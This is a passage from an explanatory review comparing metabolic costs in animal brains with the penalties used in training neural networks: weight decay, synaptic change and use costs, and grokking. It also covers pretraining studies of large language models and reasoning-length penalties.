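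An animal that spends longer feeding to fuel a larger brain has less time to watch for predators or look for mates. Young animals have a harder problem, because a growing brain needs energy before the animal is skilled enough to find much food. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that parents solve this problem by feeding their young. Birds that feed their chicks in the nest have larger adult brains for their body size than birds whose chicks find their own food, even though the self-feeding chicks hatch with better-developed brains. Across vertebrates, brain growth often slows sharply when parents stop providing for their young. These findings are also correlations, and species with long parental care differ from others in many ways.

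A brain that finds more food increases the animal's energy supply and so can support its own growth, but a circuit that gives better answers lowers the loss without lowering λ. A constant λ also applies in full from the first step of training, before the network can do anything useful. The closest counterpart to parental feeding would be a lower λ early in training, which might have helped Manir and Rupa's four-layer network learn at λ = 0.002.

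## Simulations that add energy or evolutionary costs to neural networks

Researchers can penalize any part of a simulated network and measure how learning changes, which they can't do in an animal. Most who have tried this wanted to understand brains, and they used penalties that differ from weight decay.

### Size, change and use

Weight decay puts a price on size, the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is the same however the weights reached their values and however often the network uses them. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, put the price on change instead. In their model, a synapse uses energy in proportion to how far its strength moves, up or down:

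change = sum over all weights and steps of |new value − old value|

Li and van Rossum's formula counts only changes in a weight, so a weight that stays at 100 uses no energy and one that goes from 0 to 1 and back uses 2 units. They chose this simple formula because little is known about how much energy a real synapse needs to change. Their results were similar when they raised the size of each change to other powers between 0 and about 2, and when only strengthening a synapse used energy.

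A third price falls on use. A synapse passes on a signal each time the neuron before it fires, and a stronger synapse lets more current through, so

use = sum over all weights of firing rate × strength

*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) simulates a network of spiking neurons and includes a term of this kind. It also includes a maintenance term for the energy that keeps synapses alive and stable after learning. The maintenance term is the closest to weight decay, but it is proportional to the total strength of the synapses rather than the sum of their squares.

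Musat's two-weight network shows how the three penalties can favor different weights. Training on 1 + 1 = 2 moves its weights from (−1, 1) to (0, 2), and weight decay then moves them to (1, 1), which fits the example equally well.

| Price | Stop at (0, 2) | Continue to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Size (sum of squares) | 4 | 2 |
| Change (total movement) | 2 | 4 |
| Use (weight × input, for 1 + 1) | 2 | 2 |

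A penalty on size favors (1, 1), a penalty on change favors stopping at (0, 2), and a penalty on use favors neither. If the size penalty used absolute values, as the maintenance term in the spiking network does, it would be 2 for both solutions and would not move the network to (1, 1). If the first input were usually larger than the second, a penalty on use would favor (0, 2).

Moving to (1, 1) can still save energy in the long run. Suppose each unit of squared weight takes 0.001 units of energy per step to maintain. The move takes 2 units and then saves 0.002 per step, so it recovers that energy after 1,000 steps. An animal that needs the skill for less time than that would do better with the first solution. Weight decay accounts for the maintenance energy in this calculation but not the energy used to make the move.

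### How much movement ordinary training wastes

Li and van Rossum trained a single artificial neuron with 1,000 inputs to sort random patterns into two classes. Each correction partly undid earlier ones, so the weights wandered much like a random walk. Learning 1,900 patterns, close to the neuron's limit of 2,000, took about 900 times as much energy as moving every weight directly to its final value would have. For a network with one hidden layer that learned to recognize handwritten digits, the factor was at least 20.

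To reduce this waste, they split each weight into a transient part, which can fade, and a persistent part. Corrections build up in the transient part, and the neuron adds them to the persistent part only when one of them passes a threshold. The idea comes partly from the fly experiments, in which short-lived memory took less energy than long-term memory. The total energy is then

c × (sum over steps of the size of the transient parts) + (total change in the persistent parts)

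where c is the energy needed to maintain a unit of transient weight for one step. If c is zero and nothing fades, the network can wait until the end of training to make its changes permanent, and its energy use falls to the minimum. As c rises, it has to make them permanent more often, until the split saves nothing. This model puts a price on size for temporary weights and a price on change for permanent ones, whereas weight decay treats all weights alike.

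van Rossum and Pache (2024), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, compared total movement with the number of updates, however small. They trained networks to recognize digits with 95% accuracy. Making the hidden layer ten times as wide raised total movement about 2.7 times and the number of updates about 5.6 times. When they allowed only a fixed subnetwork of 60 to 100 hidden neurons to learn, the energy no longer depended on the size of the whole network.

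In preliminary runs, van Rossum and Pache found that regularization had no significant effect on the energy used for learning, and they left it out. Favoring small weights therefore does not necessarily save energy when the energy is spent on changing the weights. They also avoided the loss function that most grokking experiments use, because it keeps the weights growing.

Penalizing weight changes could even hurt generalization. In *Lazy learning*, Pache and van Rossum (2023) tested a rule that updates a network only when it gets an example wrong. For the same accuracy on handwritten digits, ordinary training used 2.2 to 4.5 times as much energy. But the rule never reached ordinary training's 97.5% test accuracy within 50 epochs. A second version, which also keeps updating on any example the network has ever got wrong, fixed this while using at most 17% of the 60,000 training images. On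 a larger set of 240,000 images, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons matched ordinary training's best accuracy 7.6 times as fast.

Pache and van Rossum did not test modular addition, but the first rule would probably delay or prevent grokking there. Once a network had memorized its training sums, the rule would make no corrections unless weight decay shrank the weights enough to bring errors back. The second version would save little energy, because an untrained network gets nearly every sum wrong and would keep training on nearly all of them.

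### What synapses use energy for

Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, used data from rat brains to compare the energy synapses use to change their strength (plasticity) with the energy they use to transmit signals. By adding up the energy used in the chemical steps of plasticity in one dendritic spine, the tiny outgrowth on which a neuron receives signals, he estimated that plasticity uses 4.0 to 11.2% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission, which uses about 8.4 million molecules of ATP per spine per minute.

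Nearly all of the energy for plasticity goes to phosphorylation, the attachment of phosphate groups that switch proteins on or off. It takes 310,000 to 910,000 ATP a minute, depending on how many sites on the active proteins take part, while making new proteins takes only about 3,700. The phosphorylation estimate is based on measurements of a single protein, because there are almost no data on how fast the others react during learning. If every protein in the spine's signaling structure were fully active, phosphorylation alone would use nearly twice as much energy as transmission. Karbowski treats this as an upper bound, not a realistic case.

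A similar estimate leaves much of the energy in the fly experiments unexplained. Girard and colleagues estimate that the extra phosphorylation in one synapse uses 9 picojoules an hour. At that rate, the 110 millijoules they estimated for one long-term memory would supply about 12 billion synapses for an hour, far more than a fly's brain contains. They suggest measuring whether learning two associations takes twice as much energy as learning one. If it does, that would point to synapses as the main consumer.

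Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, modeled the energy that makes a synapse reliable. A synapse releases its chemical signal in packets, and the number released varies from one occasion to the next. In their model, n is the number of packets ready for release, p is the chance that each one is released, and q is the response to one packet. The average response, npq, is the strength of the synapse. The energy is

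E = 0.95 × (p / (1 − p))^(1/4) + 0.05 × n

The first term mainly represents the energy used to pump out the calcium that triggers release, and the second represents the energy used to replace packets. Neither term includes the response q. With n = 4, p = 0.5 and q = 1, the synapse has a strength of 2, a variance of 1 and an energy of 1.15. Doubling q raises the strength to 4 and doubles the standard deviation, but the energy stays the same. Under weight decay, by contrast, doubling a weight quadruples its penalty.

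In this model, energy limits precision, defined as the squared strength divided by the variance. If a synapse splits a fixed budget optimally between n and p, its precision rises as the fifth power of the budget. Doubling the energy makes it 32 times as precise, and 15% more energy is enough to double its precision.

Malkin and colleagues tested the model on five published sets of recordings from synapses before and after plasticity. The model predicted variability after plasticity better when each synapse's energy budget grew with the change in its strength than when the budget stayed fixed. The recordings did not measure energy, so Malkin and colleagues inferred the budgets from the strength and variability of the responses, and the fifth power depends on the cost formula they chose. The model also treats each synapse separately, so it does not show whether a synapse that gets more energy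 takes it from others. A parameter in an ordinary network has the same value every time the network uses it, so weight decay has no comparable penalty on reliability.

### Regulating activity and pruning connections

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, by Florin Leon, tests seven mechanisms based on features of brains on two grokking tasks. In the first, which Merrill and colleagues also used, the answer is the product of three of the 40 inputs. In the second, each example has 40,000 numbers and comes from one of four clusters, two for each answer, and 5% of the training labels are wrong. Leon added the mechanisms to a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, switched them on and off in different combinations, and ran each combination 20 times.

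Two of the seven made most of the difference. One was homeostasis, which adjusts each neuron's threshold until the neuron is active on about 12% of examples. The other was pruning, which keeps only the largest 35% of the connections into the hidden layer and updates the selection every ten epochs. On the first task, the networks reached perfect test accuracy at these average epochs:

| Mechanisms switched on | Epoch |
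|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis only | 69 |
| Pruning only | 43 |
| All except pruning | 53 |
| All except homeostasis | 35 |
| Homeostasis and pruning | 22 |
| All seven | 18 |
| All except lateral inhibition and decorrelation | 17 |

Networks with no mechanisms fitted the training examples perfectly at epoch 70, on average, and the test examples 67 epochs later. Adding all seven mechanisms also shortened this delay, to two epochs. The test set had only 100 examples, and the averages leave out any runs that never reached perfect accuracy.

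On the second task, networks without any of the mechanisms fitted the training data by step 994 but did not reach 90% test accuracy within 5,000 steps. With homeostasis alone, networks reached 100% test accuracy at about step 2,571. Pruning could partly replace homeostasis. All 12 combinations with pruning but without homeostasis reached 90% test accuracy, and seven reached 100%. When homeostasis was on, adding pruning usually made networks reach 90% sooner but 100% later.

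Neither of the two successful mechanisms is a penalty like weight decay. Homeostasis sets a target for neurons' activity, so it makes overactive neurons harder to activate, as a penalty on activity would, but it also makes silent neurons easier to activate, which would raise energy use. Pruning sets a quota on the number of connections without penalizing the size of those that remain. This is closer to clamping the parameter norm, as in Truong and colleagues' experiments.

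Leon added two penalties to the loss. One is on large homeostatic thresholds, but gradient descent does not adjust those thresholds, so the penalty should have little effect on what the network learns. The other is on correlated activity between neurons. This penalty can affect learning, but networks did just as well on the first task without it.

The best networks would still use little energy if activity consumed it. In the 15 fastest combinations on the first task, hidden neurons were silent about 88% of the time, compared with 58% in the 15 slowest. Leon kept weight decay on in every run, at λ = 0.01 for the first task and 0.0001 for the second. The experiments therefore show that other mechanisms can speed up grokking, but not that they can replace weight decay. Weight decay may even have influenced which weights were pruned, since pruning removes the smallest ones.

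### Flexible and fixed strategies in transformers

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested the prediction from evolutionary biology that plasticity within an animal's lifetime should do best when the environment changes often and gives reliable cues. A transformer can work out an answer from examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or rely on what training has stored in its parameters (in-weights learning). Ku and colleagues compare in-context learning with plasticity and in-weights learning with slow genetic change. They claim only that the learning modes resemble their biological counterparts in function, not that they share a mechanism.

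In the first task, the prompt gives ten points on a sine wave, and the network has to predict the wave's height at another position. A stability setting, α, controls how much the wave changes between training steps, from a new wave every time (α = 0) to the same wave throughout (α = 1). Random noise in the ten points makes them less reliable cues.

The second task uses images of 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labeled characters, one of which matches the character the network must label. The network can copy the label from the prompt or recall it. Here α controls how long the hidden labels last. The reliability setting, ρ, is the probability that a label in the prompt is correct, and it ranges from 0.5 (useless) to 1.

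Ku and colleagues trained small transformers for 50,000 steps at each combination of settings. They then gave the networks prompts that contradicted the task the networks had been learning, to see whether the answers followed the prompt or the stored information. As predicted, networks relied on the prompt when the environment changed often and the cues were reliable, and mostly on stored information when the environment was stable. In the character task, cue reliability mattered most until α reached about 0.95.

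In the sine task, raising the stability setting α makes the waves more alike as well as slower to change, because each new wave is a weighted average of the previous wave and a random one. At α = 0.8, their heights and phases vary only a third as much as at α = 0, so a fixed guess is more accurate even if the network cannot follow the changes.

Some networks switched strategy during training. In the character task with constant labels, networks first copied from the prompt and gradually came to rely on stored labels. Ku and colleagues compare this with genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed an environmental trigger becomes inherited. In Conrad Waddington's experiments, heat made some fruit fly pupae develop wings without the usual cross-veins. After Waddington bred from those flies for generations, the trait appeared without the heat. In the sine task at α = 0.8, networks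 switched from relying on a stored guess to using the prompt. Ku and colleagues liken this switch to grokking.

### When the flexible strategy persists

The prediction failed in one case. Networks in the character task kept copying from the prompt even when cues were perfect and labels never changed. In biology, selection should disfavor plasticity in such an environment because plasticity takes resources to maintain. Ku and colleagues suggest that the flexible strategy may have a negligible maintenance cost in transformers, or that the fixed strategy may have too high an acquisition cost.

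Both strategies give the right answer every time in this case. Once a network copies reliably, its loss is close to zero, and learning the 1,623 labels as well would hardly lower it. That may be enough to explain why the network never switches. Lack of exposure is a less likely reason, because the network had to label each character about 3,900 times on average during training.

Weight decay could break the tie, possibly in favor of copying, because a table of 1,623 labels may well need a larger parameter norm than a circuit that works for every character. If so, the flexible strategy would need less maintenance, the reverse of the usual assumption in biology. Ignoring the prompt would not reduce computation during training, since the network processes the prompt in any case. Ku and colleagues did not vary λ or compare the norms of the two circuits, so the maintenance each requires remains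 unknown.

They did study acquisition cost, meaning how hard each strategy is to learn. They measured it by adding up the loss over the whole of training in an environment that strongly favored that strategy. The total was lower for copying in the character task and for storing in the sine task, and in each task networks adopted the strategy with the lower total first. This match is partly true by definition, because a strategy that networks learn quickly will have a low total loss.

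Varying how hard the fixed strategy is to learn gives better evidence. Ku and colleagues reduced the number of characters in steps from 1,623 to 100, with α = 0.999 and 95% of the prompt labels correct. Seeing every character at least once takes about 12,000 random draws with 1,623 characters but only about 460 with 100, which makes the fixed strategy of storing labels easier to learn. With the full set, networks relied more on the prompt from early on and throughout training. With 100 characters, they relied on stored labels at first and switched to the prompt later.

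It did not change which strategy the networks ended with, and the cues in this experiment were not perfect, so the result does not show that acquisition cost explains the exception. A more direct test would reduce the number of characters while keeping the cues perfect and the labels constant. If acquisition cost is the obstacle, networks with few characters should end up relying on stored labels. But a smaller table probably also needs a smaller parameter norm, so the test would need runs at λ = 0 to separate the cost of learning the labels from the cost of keeping them.

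## What large language models are charged for: weights, computation and tokens

A network that learns modular addition trains on the same few thousand sums thousands of times and can memorize them all. A large language model spends pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, learning to predict the next token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. It trains on billions or trillions of tokens and usually sees each text about once. Because it never fits the text perfectly, weight decay can't determine which perfect solution it reaches, as happens in Musat's two-weight network. Developers still use weight decay, most often with λ = 0.1.

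### When the model sees each text once

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) reports training runs of a 124-million-parameter language model for 50,000 steps, with the weight decay coefficient λ set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Even at λ = 0, the model predicted new text almost as well as its training text, so there was little memorization for weight decay to remove. Weight decay still helped by lowering the final training loss. If it worked by trading fit for a smaller weight norm, it should have raised that loss.

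They traced the improvement to the effective learning rate, which Lyle and colleagues also emphasize in grokking. When they trained a model without weight decay but adjusted the step size to give updates the same relative size, its loss followed the same curve. A different step-size schedule could therefore replace the penalty, at least in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a less precise format that developers commonly use to save time and memory, the replacement runs broke down midway. In a related test with longer passages and a larger step size, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay broke down late in training, while runs with it stayed stable. (The rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues found in grokking networks stop learning instead of making the loss jump.)

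Weight decay was also much weaker in these runs than in typical grokking experiments. With λ = 0.1 and the step sizes that D'Angelo and colleagues used, 50,000 steps of weight decay alone would leave about 19% of a parameter's starting value. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, decay alone would leave only about 0.005% by step 10,000, around the time the network generalized.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and measured how much better the finished model predicted its training text than new text. In a model with a billion parameters, this gap shrank steadily as λ rose, which is closer to the traditional role of weight decay. The result is in tension with the claim by D'Angelo and colleagues that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but the measurements may be compatible.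 D'Angelo and colleagues used a smaller model and a λ of at most 0.3, and a gap that is already small can still shrink.

Han and colleagues also found a benefit of higher weight decay that pretraining loss does not capture. They trained a billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter, well beyond the 20 or so that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Its loss on new text was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1. But after further training on reasoning tasks, the λ = 0.3 version performed best and the λ = 0.1 version worst.

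One possible reason is that stronger weight decay lowers the rank of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. Each is a product of two smaller matrices, and weight decay on these factors acts as a penalty on the rank of the product, much like the low-rank penalty that Notsawo and colleagues used. The rank fell by about half at λ = 1 but stayed close to its maximum at the usual 0.1. Han and colleagues conjecture that lower rank keeps a model from fitting incidental details of its pretraining text, but they did not test whether it causes the later improvement.

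### Forgetting what the data no longer support

Weight decay also weakens what a language model learned earlier unless later text keeps reinforcing it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted test questions into the early training text of a model with 124 million parameters, repeating some of them 144 times, and then continued training on clean text. After about 12 billion more tokens, the model did no better on the repeated questions than on questions it had never seen.

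Bordt and colleagues calculated how much of an old parameter update would survive the weight decay at every later step. Models forgot faster than this calculation predicted, and exposure to new text also affected forgetting, so weight decay is only a partial explanation. The researchers inferred from the published training settings of Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, that it had forgotten the text it saw at the beginning of training.

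What a language model has learned fades without maintenance, as skills do in González-Forero's brain model. But maintaining a fact means training the model on text that repeats it, which takes no more computation than training it on a new fact.

### When text repeats

Memorizing becomes more useful when a model sees the same text many times, and the best λ rises. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text and searched for the best training settings at each size:

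| Parameters | Passes through the text | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. At the usual setting, the model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted new text worse than the one with 600 million. When weight decay was tuned, every increase in size improved the predictions.

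Other papers also find that stronger weight decay can help when training repeats data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best λ rose with the number of passes over the data and reached 1.6 for a model with only 30 million parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares λ = 0.1 with λ = 1. When models were trained on each text once, λ = 1 gave a higher loss at every training budget. When they were trained repeatedly on the same 250 million tokens, it gave a lower loss once training used more than about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports a benefit from applying weight decay to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, when the model uses the same embeddings for input and output.

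These results fit the idea that weight decay matters most when a network could memorize its data. They don't show that weight decay removes memorizing circuits from language models, because the researchers measured the loss on new text, not the norm each circuit needs. Raising λ also changes the effective learning rate. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained image networks with many passes through the data, runs with the same λ ended with the same training loss and parameter norm but different test errors, depending on the step size earlier in training. The total loss was therefore equal across these runs and can't explain why some had lower test error.

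The best λ also depends on how developers use the model. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately and averaged their logits. Large groups performed best when each member was trained with less weight decay and more passes over the data, so that it overfitted more than a model meant to work alone. The researchers suggest that members trained this way learn different aspects of the data, which averaging combines.

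### Looking for grokking in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a public language model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten versions saved at equal intervals during pretraining, using 10,000 training passages and 10,000 test questions in each of four fields, including math and coding. They counted a passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of passages with groups of test questions on similar subjects. In the math examples they show, answers improved well after the loss on the matching passages had leveled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model memorized later. The improvement came at different times for different groups, so the model did not grok all at once.

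The sudden improvements are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise around that time. Only the length of the delay, which depends on the pairing, is very informative. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that low loss need not mean memorization when a model sees most passages only once. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues gave each saved version of the model extra training before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the delays.

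Muckatira and colleagues instead used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". They sorted the pairs by whether the critical phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and recorded when accuracy on each group of pairs reached 80%. In the main runs, with 60 million parameters, the models reached that accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on pairs with familiar phrases for five kinds of grammar. A sixth kind showed no delay.

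To check whether these delays arose by chance, they randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times, and rarely found delays as long. Word frequency could still explain the delays, because phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which the model may learn sooner. The delay is also milder than in modular addition.

Neither group varied λ, so neither linked the delay to weight decay. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia models do much of their memorizing before their scores on basic grammar first level off. One would expect this order from grokking, but the memorized passages and the grammar test are different tasks.

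Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that generalization in large models can appear and disappear during training. In one test, they gave OLMo3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, a series of subtraction and addition problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem broke the pattern, so the model had to do the arithmetic instead of continuing the count. It scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable.

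A constant λ is unlikely to explain changes in both directions. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which ones prevail. In a small experiment, they continued training a saved version of the model on text chosen to favor either doing the arithmetic or continuing the count. Each choice made the intended behavior more stable. This supports a role for the data, but the experiment did not measure how much capacity each circuit uses. If the explanation is right, capacity would resemble a brain's limited energy budget more closely than weight decay does, because capacity used by one circuit would be unavailable to others.

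### The same arithmetic for every circuit

In a standard dense network, nearly every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each contributes about one multiplication and one addition, so

operations per token ≈ 2 × number of parameters

A dense model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, or 14 trillion for a text of 1,000 tokens, excluding the part of attention that takes more work as the text gets longer. This count doesn't depend on the magnitude of the parameters, and ordinary hardware performs the multiplication even when a parameter is zero. The amount of arithmetic is also the same whether the network looks up an answer or calculates it.

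The main structural difference from a brain is that a useless circuit in a dense network doesn't increase the computation needed to run the network, whereas useless brain tissue continues to consume energy. Developers fix the network's size before training, and the computer performs all the operations whether or not they are useful. Weight decay can therefore shrink useless parameters to almost nothing without saving any computation.

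Developers can reduce the computation needed to run a model by choosing a smaller network. Kim and colleagues combined eight models of 300 million parameters each, which together need about 4.8 billion operations per token. They then trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate the group. This model needs about 0.6 billion operations per token and kept 83% of the group's advantage over the best single model of that size trained in the ordinary way. Here the aim of reducing computation affects the final network through the developers' choice, not through λ.

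Unlike a dense model, OLMoE has many separate parts, called experts, in each layer, and a router sends each token to only some of them. A network that used 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token would need about 2 billion operations per token instead of 14 billion. But such networks usually activate the same number of experts for every token, so the number of operations still does not depend on which experts the router selects. Li and colleagues found that passages on related subjects came to follow more similar routes after the model had memorized them. This may reflect more general processing, but sharing a route does not by itself reduce the number of operations.

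Pruning is another exception, since a network needs less computation if developers remove connections and the hardware can skip them. Weight decay can prepare a network for pruning by shrinking unimportant weights. For example, the matrices whose rank fell by half in Han and colleagues' models might work in a narrower form. But someone has to rebuild the network to obtain the savings, and the savings do not lower the training loss.

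### A price on written reasoning

Length penalties come closer to charging a model for its running cost. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every token they write takes another round of computation. At 14 billion operations per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 14 trillion operations and 5,000 take 70 trillion. Developers can discourage unnecessary length during reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model tries problems and training strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward. A simple version of the reward is

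reward = (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − β × (tokens written / 1,000)

where β is the price of 1,000 tokens. Suppose that a model can solve a set of hard problems in three ways. It gets 30% right if it answers at once, 60% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 80% with 5,000. The average rewards for these invented figures are:

| β | Answer at once | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
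| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.20 |

Long reasoning scores highest when the penalty β is below 0.05, short reasoning when β is between 0.05 and 0.3, and no reasoning when β is above 0.3. If short and long reasoning were equally accurate, as they might be on easy problems, short reasoning would score higher at any positive penalty.

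A length penalty therefore matches metabolic cost on the first three of the five questions. It can break ties between solutions that perform equally well, it trades off against performance, and raising it can change which solution wins. On the fourth question, what is penalized, the match is close but incomplete. Tokens take computation and therefore electricity, but the formula penalizes a small model as much per token as a large one. On the fifth, the formula penalizes each token but sets no budget. A fixed maximum length would be closer to a budget, because tokens used on one step would leave fewer for the next.

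The length penalty also applies only to tokens the model writes, so knowledge it never uses adds nothing to the penalty, whereas most of a brain's energy goes to maintenance. A length penalty doesn't necessarily favor general rules either. If training problems repeat, recalling a memorized answer may take the fewest tokens, and the penalty would then favor the memorized solution that weight decay works against in grokking.
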